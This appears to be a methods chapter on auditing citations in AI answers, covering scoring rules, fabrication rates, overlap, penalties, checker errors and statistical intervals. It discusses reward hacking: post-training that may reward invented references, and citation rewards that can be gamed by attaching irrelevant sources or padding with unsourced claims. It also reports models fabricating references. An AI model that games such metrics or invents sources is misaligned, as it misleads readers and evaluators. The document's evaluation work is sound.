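Precision is undefined for an answer with no citations, so a scorer can exclude the answer, set its precision to 0 as if it had cited badly, or set it to 1 as if it had cited perfectly. The answer's recall is 0 if at least one claim needs a source.

*CiteEval* reports two scores. "Full" averages the ratings of all statements that need a source and penalises those without one. "Cited" leaves out statements without a citation, on the grounds that users of a commercial search product see only the sources it cites. GPT-4o beats Llama 3 70B on "Cited" (0.949 to 0.926), but Llama beats GPT-4o on "Full" (0.909 to 0.898). The choice of score matters more for LongCite-9B, a model trained specifically to cite sources, which is about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo on "Cited" (0.843 and 0.839) but far behind on "Full" (0.564 and 0.724). If a missing citation scores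 zero, LongCite left out about a third of the citations it needed, since 0.564/0.843 is about 0.67.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, use a more elaborate rule as part of the reward for training a deep research model. A judge model rates each claim. If the claim has citations, its recall r is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and its precision p is 1 or 0 depending on whether the sources are relevant. If it has none, the judge decides whether it needs one, and

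r = 1 − NeedCite, p = 1

where NeedCite is 1 for a claim that needs a source and 0 otherwise. The rule combines r and p into an F1 for each claim and averages these over the answer. The citation reward is then

0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that lead to a retrieved passage

and the second part is 0 if the answer cites nothing.

Naboulsi scores whole answers. An answer counts as fabricated if at least one of its citations is, and an uncited answer counts as not fabricated. Naboulsi includes uncited answers because leaving them out would hide how often a model refrains from citing when it has no source.

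The table applies these rules to four answers, each making ten claims. Eight of the claims need a source in every answer except the third, where none do. The two *CiteEval* scores are based on the assumption that missing and invented sources both get the lowest rating.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | "Cited" | "Full" | DR Tulu reward | Naboulsi's coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites 4 claims, all soundly | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.76 | not fabricated |
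| Cites nothing | undefined | 0 | no score | 0 | 0.12 | not fabricated |
| Cites nothing and needs nothing | undefined | undefined | no score | no score | 0.60 | not fabricated |
| Cites 8 claims, 4 soundly and 4 with invented sources | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.56 | fabricated |

Recall and "Full" give the first and last answers the same score, so a model with no real sources left to cite can invent some without lowering its score. The DR Tulu reward does penalise invented sources, because they don't lead to any retrieved passage.

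But it takes 0.4 from the third answer for having no citations, although that answer needs none. Attaching one irrelevant passage to one of its ten claims would lower the average F1 to 0.9 but raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.94. This may have done little harm, since Shao and colleagues trained the model on research questions, where an answer without sources is nearly always a failure. The rule would be a poor choice for a general chatbot.

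The rule also gives full marks to every claim that needs no source, so padding an answer with such claims raises its average. LongCite's developers found that it outperformed leading commercial models, but *CiteEval* doesn't reproduce this result. Xu and colleagues suspect that the developers got it because they used an older metric that also gives full marks to these claims.

Giving answers without citations a score of zero can largely determine how models compare. Existing open deep research models don't output citations, so they get citation scores of 0 on one of the four benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used. Their model beat Tongyi DeepResearch by 42 points on that benchmark and by 5 to 9 points on the other three. The zeros presumably explain much of the difference between these margins, and a reader who saw only the 42-point result would overestimate how much better the model's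 research was.

### Overlap when some runs cite nothing

The Jaccard overlap of two empty lists is also undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Pykälä and Kaski set it to 0. Schulte and colleagues exclude the pair, because two answers without citations agree but don't show which sources are stable. If only one list is empty, they score the pair 0. For runs on the same day, they instead drop every run without a citation.

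Suppose a product answers a question ten times. Six answers cite nothing, and the other four cite exactly the same pages. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 15 have two empty source lists, 24 have one, and 6 have none.

| Rule | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two empty lists score 0 | 6/45 = 0.13 |
| Exclude pairs of empty lists | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| Two empty lists score 1 | 21/45 = 0.47 |
| Drop all runs without citations | 6/6 = 1.00 |

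The same ten runs look almost random under the first rule and perfectly stable under the last. The choice of rule did not affect the citation overlap that Pykälä and Kaski reported, because every report in their study cited at least 66 pages. It matters a great deal for a product like ChatGPT, which cited nothing in more than half of its runs. The clearest way to report such a case is to give both the share of runs that cite anything, here 40 percent, and the overlap among those runs.

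### Rates that change with the denominator

Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2 percent of all responses, but it answered only 47.9 percent of the requests, so 21.3 percent of the references it gave were fabricated (10.2/47.9 = 0.213). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0 percent of all responses and hardly ever declined, so its rate is nearly the same by either measure.

| Per 100 requests | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.5 |
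|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | fewer than 3 |
| Invented title | 10 | 13 |
| Title of a real paper | 38 | 84 to 87 |
| Invented share of references given | 21% | 13% |

Opus puts fewer invented references into a document, but a given reference is more likely to be real if it comes from Sonnet. Both rates are correct, and a report that gives only one will mislead readers who need the other.

There is little sign here that declining requests makes a model's remaining answers more reliable by removing those it would have got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that rarely declined, fabricated between 13.0 and 22.4 percent of its responses, judging by the published figures. Opus 4.8 declined half of the requests and still invented 21.3 percent of the references it gave. But the two models may differ in other ways, so a proper test would compare them on the passages that both answered.

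Another denominator leaves out wrong answers. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, distinguish *citation failure*, a correct answer with incomplete sources, from *response failure*, a wrong answer that no source could support. In their example, the documents name Kinshasa as the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and report a coup there on 28 March 2004. Dating the coup to 1960 is a response failure, while giving the right date but citing only one of the two documents needed is a citation failure.

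They therefore score citations only on questions the model answered correctly. On questions that need two to four passages, GPT-5.2 cited 80.2 percent of the necessary passages overall and 87.0 percent when its answer was right. The filter can also change a ranking. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Phi-4 on all questions (66.2 percent to 64.7) but lower on correctly answered ones (74.2 percent to 75.4). Phi-4 got only 36 percent of the questions right and GPT-OSS-120B got 64 percent, so the second comparison scores Phi-4 on a smaller and probably easier set of questions.

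### What a request for sources does

Scoring rules matter because developers train models to score well. Naboulsi, citing 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues, notes that standard training and evaluation reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. This could lead models to invent references, which would be a case of *reward hacking*, or doing well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

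Naboulsi looked for signs of this in *post-training*, the process that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant. Naboulsi tested three families of open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at four stages: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on preferences between answers, and the final release.

These twelve models answered 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third concerned things that don't exist, so that any source for them would have to be invented. Each model saw every question in four forms:

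- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs and no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers. The table gives the estimated share with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Question alone | Citations requested |
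|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9% | 1% |
| Post-trained models | 34% | 74% |

Asking for a longer answer raised the share for post-trained models to only about 45 percent, so length explains a small part of the increase. The effect was similar in all three subjects, but its size is less certain. The figures in the table include the correction described earlier, in which the judge model re-examined many of the references Naboulsi had first accepted because they matched an index. Without that correction, the increase was from 32 to 57 percent. The judge also made mistakes, so even the corrected figures are approximate.

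The figures for base models reflect how rarely the models cite sources more than how honest they are. Depending on the family, these models gave citations in only 5 to 21 percent of their answers, and Naboulsi counts the rest as not fabricated. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which cites often. Its raw fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when the prompt requested citations, much as a post-trained model's does. In the larger set, the increase for post-trained models remained, but the decrease for base models mostly disappeared.

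Part of the increase comes from answers containing more citations. The request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, and one invented citation is enough to make an answer count as fabricated. If each citation has a 30 percent chance of being invented, an answer with three citations has a 66 percent chance of counting as fabricated (1 − 0.7³). In the fifteen-model analysis, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much for post-trained models as for base models. With the number of citations held constant, that factor fell to 2.28. The request therefore seems to do more than add citations, but the added citations account for a large part of its effect.

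The note about uncertainty instead reduced the share of answers with any citation, from 68 percent for the question alone to 32 percent. The effect was far larger for some models than for others.

These results don't fit well with Naser's conclusion that models invent references only on request. Even without a request, a third of the answers from Naboulsi's post-trained models contained an invented reference. The results probably differ because Naboulsi's questions are about particular cases and papers, which makes it natural to name a work in the answer, while Naser's prompts asked for explanations of a topic. Neither study measures how often invented references appear in everyday answers.

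### Whether this is reward hacking

Naboulsi trained a simple program to see what a careless grader would reward. It chose between answers by four surface features: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the venues look. It had no information about whether the sources exist. After training on answers from the two Tülu 3 families, it chose the final OLMo 2 model's answer over the base model's in 86 percent of 3,600 pairs.

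That preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number, the program preferred the post-trained model's answer 52 percent of the time, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The test therefore gives reason to think that a grader who counts citations would favour the model that invents more of them, but not that realistic-looking details would fool a grader. The program also seems to have learned its preference from examples labelled as post-trained or base. If so, the 86 percent mainly shows that citation counts distinguish the two kinds of model. It isn't evidence that any developer's reward works this way.

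Naboulsi's main prediction about post-training failed. Naboulsi had expected fabrication to rise most steeply for real but obscure works, where a model can't recall the source and is most likely to invent one. The estimated rate for those questions rose from 5 percent in base models to 57 percent in the final ones, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. The twelve-model study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so its failure to find one would have been weak evidence on its own. With fifteen models the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known works.

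Most of the rise had also happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, when the model is fine-tuned on example answers. In that stage the model learns by imitating the examples and gets no reward, so reward hacking is a less natural explanation.

A simpler explanation is that post-trained models have learned to follow instructions. Such a model will produce two citations when the prompt demands two, and if it can't look anything up, some will be false. Naboulsi accepts that the experiment can't rule this out. That would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards and comparing how often they invent sources.

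Under either explanation, prompting a model without search for a fixed number of references is risky. Dropping the demand has a drawback too. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while freer prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. The study is small, but it suggests a problem for auditors, since a prompt that reduces invented references may just move the errors into uncited text, where a reference checker won't find them.

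### When a citation is worth the risk

Suppose two systems each answer a question with ten claims, and each claim needs one source. System A gives sound citations for four claims and none for the other six. System B gives citations for all ten, of which seven are sound and three have invented sources.

A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4/1.4, or 0.57. B has a precision and recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.70. B scores higher even though three of its sources are invented and none of A's are.

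An explicit penalty lets the auditor decide how heavily to count fabrication. A sound citation gains 1 point, a missing one scores 0, and a fabricated one loses λ points. With 4 sound citations and no fabrications, A scores 4. With 7 sound citations and 3 fabrications, B scores 7 − 3λ. The scores are equal at λ = 1, and A's is higher when a fabrication loses more points than a sound citation gains.

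The penalty also determines when a system should cite at all. If it is confident to degree p that a source is sound, citing it earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, while silence earns 0. Citing is worthwhile if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty (λ) | A's score | B's score | Confidence needed to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | any |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 75% |
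| 9 | 4 | −20 | 90% |

A and B score the same when the required confidence is 50 percent because B cites six more claims than A and gets three of those six right.

F1 also has a low threshold for adding a citation. With one citation per claim, F1 equals 2s/(c + n), where s is the number of sound citations, c the number of citations and n the number of claims. Adding a citation with a chance p of being sound raises the expected F1 if p is greater than s/(c + n), which is half the current F1. To raise its expected F1, System A should therefore add any source it estimates is at least 29 percent likely to be sound. A system that hasn't cited anything yet should add any source with the slightest chance. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50 percent, so training on F1 encourages a model to guess.

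If any real title counts as sound, Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 38 − 10.2λ per 100 requests, where λ is the penalty for each invented reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores between about 84 − 13λ and 87 − 13λ. Opus is more cautious, but it scores higher only if λ is above about 17, because it gives over 45 fewer real references and only about three fewer invented ones. That caution may still be worthwhile in a court filing, but it makes little sense for a student looking for something to read, who can discard an invented reference in a minute.

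A high penalty also requires an accurate checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share f of sound citations and deducts λ for each. A source that is certainly sound then scores (1 − f) − fλ on average, which is negative once λ exceeds (1 − f)/f. The judge model with the fewest false rejections in the test described earlier rejected 18 percent of supported pairs. If the auditor penalised every rejection by that judge, a model would score best by citing nothing whenever λ exceeded 4.6. With a false rejection rate of 2 percent, the limit would be 49. A heavy penalty should therefore apply only to sources that a person has confirmed as fabricated.

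### Whether to penalise silence

An auditor could also charge for missing citations. If each one costs κ points, a system should cite whenever

p > (λ − κ)/(1 + λ)

With a fabrication penalty of λ = 2, the confidence a system needs before citing a source falls from 67 percent when the penalty for silence is κ = 0 to 50 percent at κ = 0.5 and to zero at κ = 2. At κ = 2, silence is penalized as much as fabrication, so a system maximizes its expected score by always citing something.

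The best reason to penalize missing citations is that an uncited claim makes the reader search for a source or discard an answer that may be good. Without a penalty, a system can also get a precision of 1 by citing one safe source and leaving everything else unsupported. This is a realistic worry, since Buchmann and Gurevych found that models tend to cite too few sources when an answer draws on several documents. Human readers also seem to care about missing sources. Xu and colleagues used the ratings in *CiteEval* to estimate how much each kind of fault lowers a citation's score, and having to add a source lowered it more than having to delete one.

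But the annotators in that study were judging citations to retrieved passages, all of which existed, so a bad citation could be misleading or redundant but not invented. When a model cites from memory, pressure to cite leads it to invent references, and Naboulsi's results suggest that it invents a great many. A reader can easily see that a claim has no citation, but has to check a reference to discover that it is fake.

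It seems right to penalize an answer for giving no sources when the system has search and the evidence is in its context, but much less than for fabricating sources. When a model has only its memory, the penalty should be zero or close to it. In both settings, the penalty should apply only to claims that need a source.

Declined answers, in which the model states that it has no reliable source, should score higher than other uncited answers. The reader then knows to look elsewhere, and penalizing the disclaimer would teach the model to leave it out or to guess. Scoring a declined answer as 0 and an unexplained missing source as −κ gives the model an incentive to disclose that it has no source. However, disclaimers are easy to write, so a model could attach one to every difficult claim, including many it could have sourced. The auditor can detect this by including some questions with well-known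 sources and counting how often the model declines them.

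## Putting the checks together and reporting the result

Every claim–source pair should get exactly one label, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. The auditor first puts the references in a standard form and groups those that name the same work, to avoid looking up the same work twice. The auditor then checks whether the work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the details of the reference are correct, in that order. The first fault decides the label. A swapped source with a wrong year counts as swapped, because correcting the year wouldn't help the reader.

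| Check | What the auditor finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Evidence that no such work exists, such as a complete table of contents without it | fabricated source |
| Existence | No trace of the work, but no evidence against it | unverifiable source |
| Support | A real work that the auditor can't read | support unknown |
| Support | A real work that doesn't support the claim | swapped source |
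| Support | A real work that supports part of the claim | partial support |
| Details | Support, but a wrong detail in the reference | supported, with a metadata error |
| Details | Support and a correct reference | supported |
| Answer without sources | A statement that the model has no reliable source | declined answer |
| Answer without sources | Claims that need a source, and no such statement | uncited answer |
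| Answer without sources | No claim that needs a source | left out of the rates |

### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor asks one product 100 questions three times each, which gives 300 answers. Sixty of them cite nothing. The model declines to give a source in 25 of those and leaves claims unsourced in the other 35. The remaining 240 answers contain 480 claim–source pairs. For simplicity, the auditor can read every real source, and each one supports its claim either fully or not at all.

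| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, reference correct | 360 | 75% |
| Supported, with a metadata error | 24 | 5% |
| Swapped source | 48 | 10% |
| Fabricated source | 36 | 7.5% |
| Unverifiable source | 12 | 2.5% |

The fabrication rate is 36/480, or 7.5 percent, if none of the 12 unverifiable sources is fabricated, and 48/480, or 10 percent, if all of them are. Leaving them out gives 36/468, or 7.7 percent, but this estimate is only accurate if unverifiable sources are fabricated about as often as the rest. That is probably too optimistic, so the range of 7.5 to 10 percent is better to report.

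The 36 fabricated sources are in 30 answers, so users will meet at least one in 10 percent of all answers and in 12.5 percent of those that cite anything. Each percentage needs its denominator, because "ten percent" could now mean the share of swapped pairs, the upper limit for fabricated pairs or the share of affected answers.

Unverifiable sources also complicate the rate per answer. Naboulsi first excluded the 355 answers (of 43,200) that cited only unverifiable sources, then repeated the analysis with every unverifiable source counted as fabricated. Showing that the conclusions held both ways is more convincing than arguing for either choice.

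To measure citation recall, the auditor would also have to count the claims that needed a source, including those in the 240 answers that cite something.

### Three runs are not three questions

The 300 answers are not independent, because they come from 100 questions asked three times each. A model may invent a source every time it is asked about an obscure subject and never do so on an easy question. Suppose that 6 of the 100 questions had an affected answer in all three runs, 4 had one in two runs, 4 had one in a single run, and 86 had none. That makes 18 + 8 + 4 = 30 affected answers, or 10 percent. The uncertainty around that figure depends on whether the auditor treats the answers as independent or groups them by question.

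| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All 300 answers treated as independent | 6.6% to 13.4% |
| Each question's average treated as one result, to predict other questions of this kind | 4.7% to 15.3% |
| Only the runs vary, to predict new runs of the same 100 questions | 8.2% to 11.8% |

The first interval is too narrow for predicting new questions and too wide for predicting new runs of the old ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where 16 models each solved 99 programming problems five times and the pooled interval was off by a factor of about two in each direction. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, also separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions. A reader of a citation audit nearly always wants to know the accuracy on similar questions.

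Treating repeated answers as independent understates the variance by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (R − 1)ρ

where R is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. In the example ρ is about 0.71, so the design effect is 2.4 and the correct interval is √2.4, or about 1.55, times as wide. The error can be larger than this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports cases where grouping related questions more than tripled the standard error.

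The auditor can get the interval by resampling. A program draws 100 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 100, keeping all three runs and all the pairs for each question drawn. It then recalculates every rate. It repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results for each rate. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. The method also works for the 7.5 percent of pairs, where answers with many citations could otherwise make the interval unreliable.

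Estimating standard errors that allow for grouping requires a reasonable number of questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that these standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups.

To compare two products, the auditor should put the same questions to both, calculate the difference between them in each resample and report the interval for that difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because there can be a real difference between two figures even when their intervals overlap. In one of Sielinski's samples, Tom's Guide had about 9.5 percent of the citations on running gear (interval 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World about 6 percent (4 to 8). Sielinski calls this a statistical tie, but the overlap alone doesn't establish one.

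### How many runs are enough

For an error rate, two or three runs are usually enough. Let q be the share of a question's answers that are affected. The variation within questions is

W = average of q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1)

and the variation between questions is

B = variance of q − W/R

With N questions, the variance of the overall rate is (B + W/R)/N. More runs per question reduce only the W/R term. In the example, W is 0.027 and B is 0.064, so unlimited runs of the same 100 questions would narrow the interval only from ±5.3 to ±5.0 points. Collecting the same 300 answers from 300 different questions, run once each, would narrow it to ±3.4 points.

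Zhou and colleagues also work out the number of runs that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget:

R = √((W/B) × (cost of a new question / cost of one more answer))

Three runs would be the best choice in the example only if a new question cost about 22 times as much as another answer. That ratio is plausible for programming problems, where a program grades each answer for almost nothing, but unlikely in a citation audit, where every extra answer adds more pairs to check. An auditor still needs more than one run to measure how much the answers vary. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of two or three runs, then spending the money on more questions.

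*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives a similar rule for audits of the brands that models recommend. It sets the number of runs at 4W/B, which is enough for 80 percent of the variation in the question averages to reflect real differences between questions. The example would need 1.7 runs, which rounds up to two. An earlier version of the paper had fixed tiers, with 15 runs for good reliability, but Żatuchin withdrew them because the figures behind them turned out to come from synthetic data in the analysis notebook. In the real data, one or two runs were enough for 250 different questions, but five runs were far too few to tell apart five versions of the same question.

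Listing the sources a product cites takes many more runs, because three runs have a 73 percent chance of missing a source that appears in a tenth of answers. For *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells such audits, put 50 buying questions to six models 15 times each in September. Ten runs typically found 92.6 to 95.2 percent of the company names found across all fifteen, but they would have found 67 percent even if no name had ever come up twice. The percentages also aren't shares of all the names the models could give, because nobody knows that total.

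The figures also depend on what counts as a source. For Sonar, the only one of the six systems with web search, a single run found 88.0 percent of the sites from all fifteen runs when Żatuchin counted every site the system returned, but 59.5 percent when only sites cited by number in the answer counted. Żatuchin concludes that the data support no universal stopping rule. An auditor can still report what share of the sources from fifteen runs were found in ten, provided the definition of a source stays fixed.

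### Correcting for the checker's errors

Suppose that the 36 fabricated labels came straight from a checking tool and nobody reviewed them. As before, d is the share of bad references that the tool flags and f is the share of sound ones it flags by mistake. If it flags a share p of all references, the estimated share that are really bad is

b = (p − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. With p at 7.5 percent and d at 95 percent, the result depends almost entirely on f:

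| Sound references flagged by mistake (f) | Corrected fabrication rate (b) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% |
| 2% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 2.8% |
| 8% | −0.6% |

A negative rate means the estimate of f is too high for these data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports three corrected rates below zero in a set where one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels.

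The auditor has to measure d and f on a large enough sample of references checked by hand. If the tool flagged 2 of 100 sound references, the true f could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent, and the corrected rate from 0.6 to 7.7 percent. With 20 flags in 1,000, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 4.8 and 6.7 percent. Near the 2 percent row, an error of one percentage point in f moves the corrected rate by about one point, while the same error in d moves it by only 0.06 points. When fabrication is rare, most of the hand labels should go to sound references. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and adding more where they narrow the interval most.

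The final interval has to include this uncertainty too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human peer reviews, combines it with sampling uncertainty. It runs 10,000 rounds, each time resampling the 82 papers, drawing new error rates for the judge that are consistent with its results on 164 hand-labelled pairs, and applying the correction. The resulting interval can be wide. With 48 hand-labelled cases on each side of a comparison, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an interval of −15 to +20 percentage points for the corrected difference.

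The correction also fails when the checker is weak, because d − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. A tool that catches one bad case in five and raises no false alarms would flag 10 percent of cases when 50 percent are bad. *Catching One in Five* (2026) therefore does not count a near-zero rate from such a tool as evidence that problems are rare.

Error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that, for one judge, the value corresponding to d − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with misleadingly high confidence, so an auditor comparing two products should label a sample of answers from each.

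### Which pairs to review by hand

In an audit this small, reviewing the doubtful pairs is better than correcting for them. The invented audit has 96 pairs labelled fabricated, swapped or unverifiable, which a person could check in a few days. That review removes the false alarms, so only the number of bad pairs that the tools accepted still has to be estimated.

Larger audits have to set priorities. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on repairing errors in two logic datasets, puts cases where the judge's output was unreadable first, then those where the judge was unsure, then those it rejected, and those it accepted last. This is a sensible default, but a favourable verdict isn't always the safest one. Naboulsi's hand checks show how much the route to a verdict matters:

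| Verdict | Upheld by hand |
|---|---|
| Real, because an index had a match | 12 of 20 |
| Fabricated, according to the judge model | 48 of 60 |
| Real, according to the judge model after the index search had failed to confirm it | 43 of 45 |

For citations, the pairs labelled fabricated should come right after the unreadable ones, because a false accusation can do harm. Unverifiable sources come next, then references accepted on a loose index match, then swapped sources.

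The auditor should also check a random sample of the pairs labelled supported, because no other step reveals what the tools missed. If the auditor samples 60 of the 384 and finds no errors, up to about 5 percent of the group, or 19 pairs, could still be wrong. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks the judge itself by drawing equal numbers from each verdict, including "insufficient evidence". An auditor who does the same must weight the results by the size of each group to get an overall rate.

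Reviewers shouldn't see the tool's verdict before they decide. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement.

### One score or several rates

A single score makes it easy to rank systems, but it doesn't show which kinds of errors they made. In the hypothetical audit, citation precision is 80 percent, and it would still be 80 percent if all 36 fabricated sources had been swapped sources instead.

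Sun and Peng tested MagTrace, an agent that searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, using a score in which citations were one part. They compared the agent with the same model answering from memory and with the same model given the abstracts from one search.

| Part of the score | Weight | From memory | One search | MagTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45% | 0.536 | 0.743 | 0.874 |
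| Detail | 25% | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.730 |
| Most confident finding is current | 15% | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Citation integrity | 15% | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Total | | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

One search nearly doubles citation integrity, but this adds only 0.06 to the total. It also makes the findings much less detailed, which the total doesn't show. Sun and Peng tried 1,771 sets of weights, and MagTrace came first under all of them because it scores highest on every part. The order of the other two depends more on the weights. If only correctness and detail counted, the model answering from memory would score higher than the single search once detail had more than about 40 percent of the weight. Sun and Peng therefore always report the four parts along with the total.

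Within citation integrity, a finding normally gets the credit of its best citation, but one nonexistent paper can reduce that credit to zero. The details of the rule matter:

| Sources cited for one finding | Credit |
|---|---|
| A real paper with its DOI, whose abstract supports the finding | 1.0 |
| The same paper by title only | 0.6 |
| The real paper with its DOI, plus an invented paper with a DOI | 0 |
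| The real paper with its DOI, plus an invented title without a DOI | 1.0 |
| An invented title only | 0 |

The third and fourth rows differ because a title that matches nothing may belong to a real paper missing from the indexes. This caution is reasonable, but it lets a model avoid the penalty by leaving out DOIs. The model answering from memory usually cited only titles.

The zero also has a limited effect on the total, since citations make up only 15 percent of it. An answer that cites a nonexistent paper for its only finding but is otherwise perfect would score 0.85, above MagTrace's average.

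A rule like this suits a database curator, who may not want to rely on any finding with an invented source. But it penalises thorough citation. If 3 percent of citations are invented, a finding with one citation loses its credit 3 percent of the time, and a finding with ten loses it 26 percent of the time. Separate rates for fabricated, swapped and unverifiable sources are more useful for an audit, along with the shares of declined and uncited answers. Anyone who needs a single score can combine those rates, using weights that suit the purpose.

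### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Nearly every choice described so far can move the result by several points, so an auditor who chooses after seeing the answers can unintentionally produce a flattering figure. Before collecting any answers, the auditor should write down the questions, the number of runs, the cut-off for a match, the indexes, the definition of each label, the main denominator and any weights. Naboulsi also published a hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When 45 legal questions turned out to break the study's date limit, Naboulsi replaced them and kept both versions.

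A small pilot helps, because some problems show up only in real answers. Sun and Peng finalized their weights after running three materials. They still changed many scoring rules after reading later answers, mostly to correct misreadings, and they published the scores with and without the changes.

| Scoring rules | From memory | One search | MagTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the later changes | 0.529 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
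| With all of them | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

The ranking stays the same, as Sun and Peng point out, but the lead of one search over memory more than triples, from 0.038 to 0.128. The size of that gain therefore depends heavily on decisions made after the fact. Readers can see this only because both rows are public. An auditor who has to change a rule midway should likewise report the results under the old and new rules side by side.

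The auditor should also save every answer and verdict, with the date and the model version. Naboulsi's judge model became stricter partway through, but the records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi had to infer when the change happened from the order of the rows. In the repeat check on 500 citations described earlier, about one verdict in six changed.
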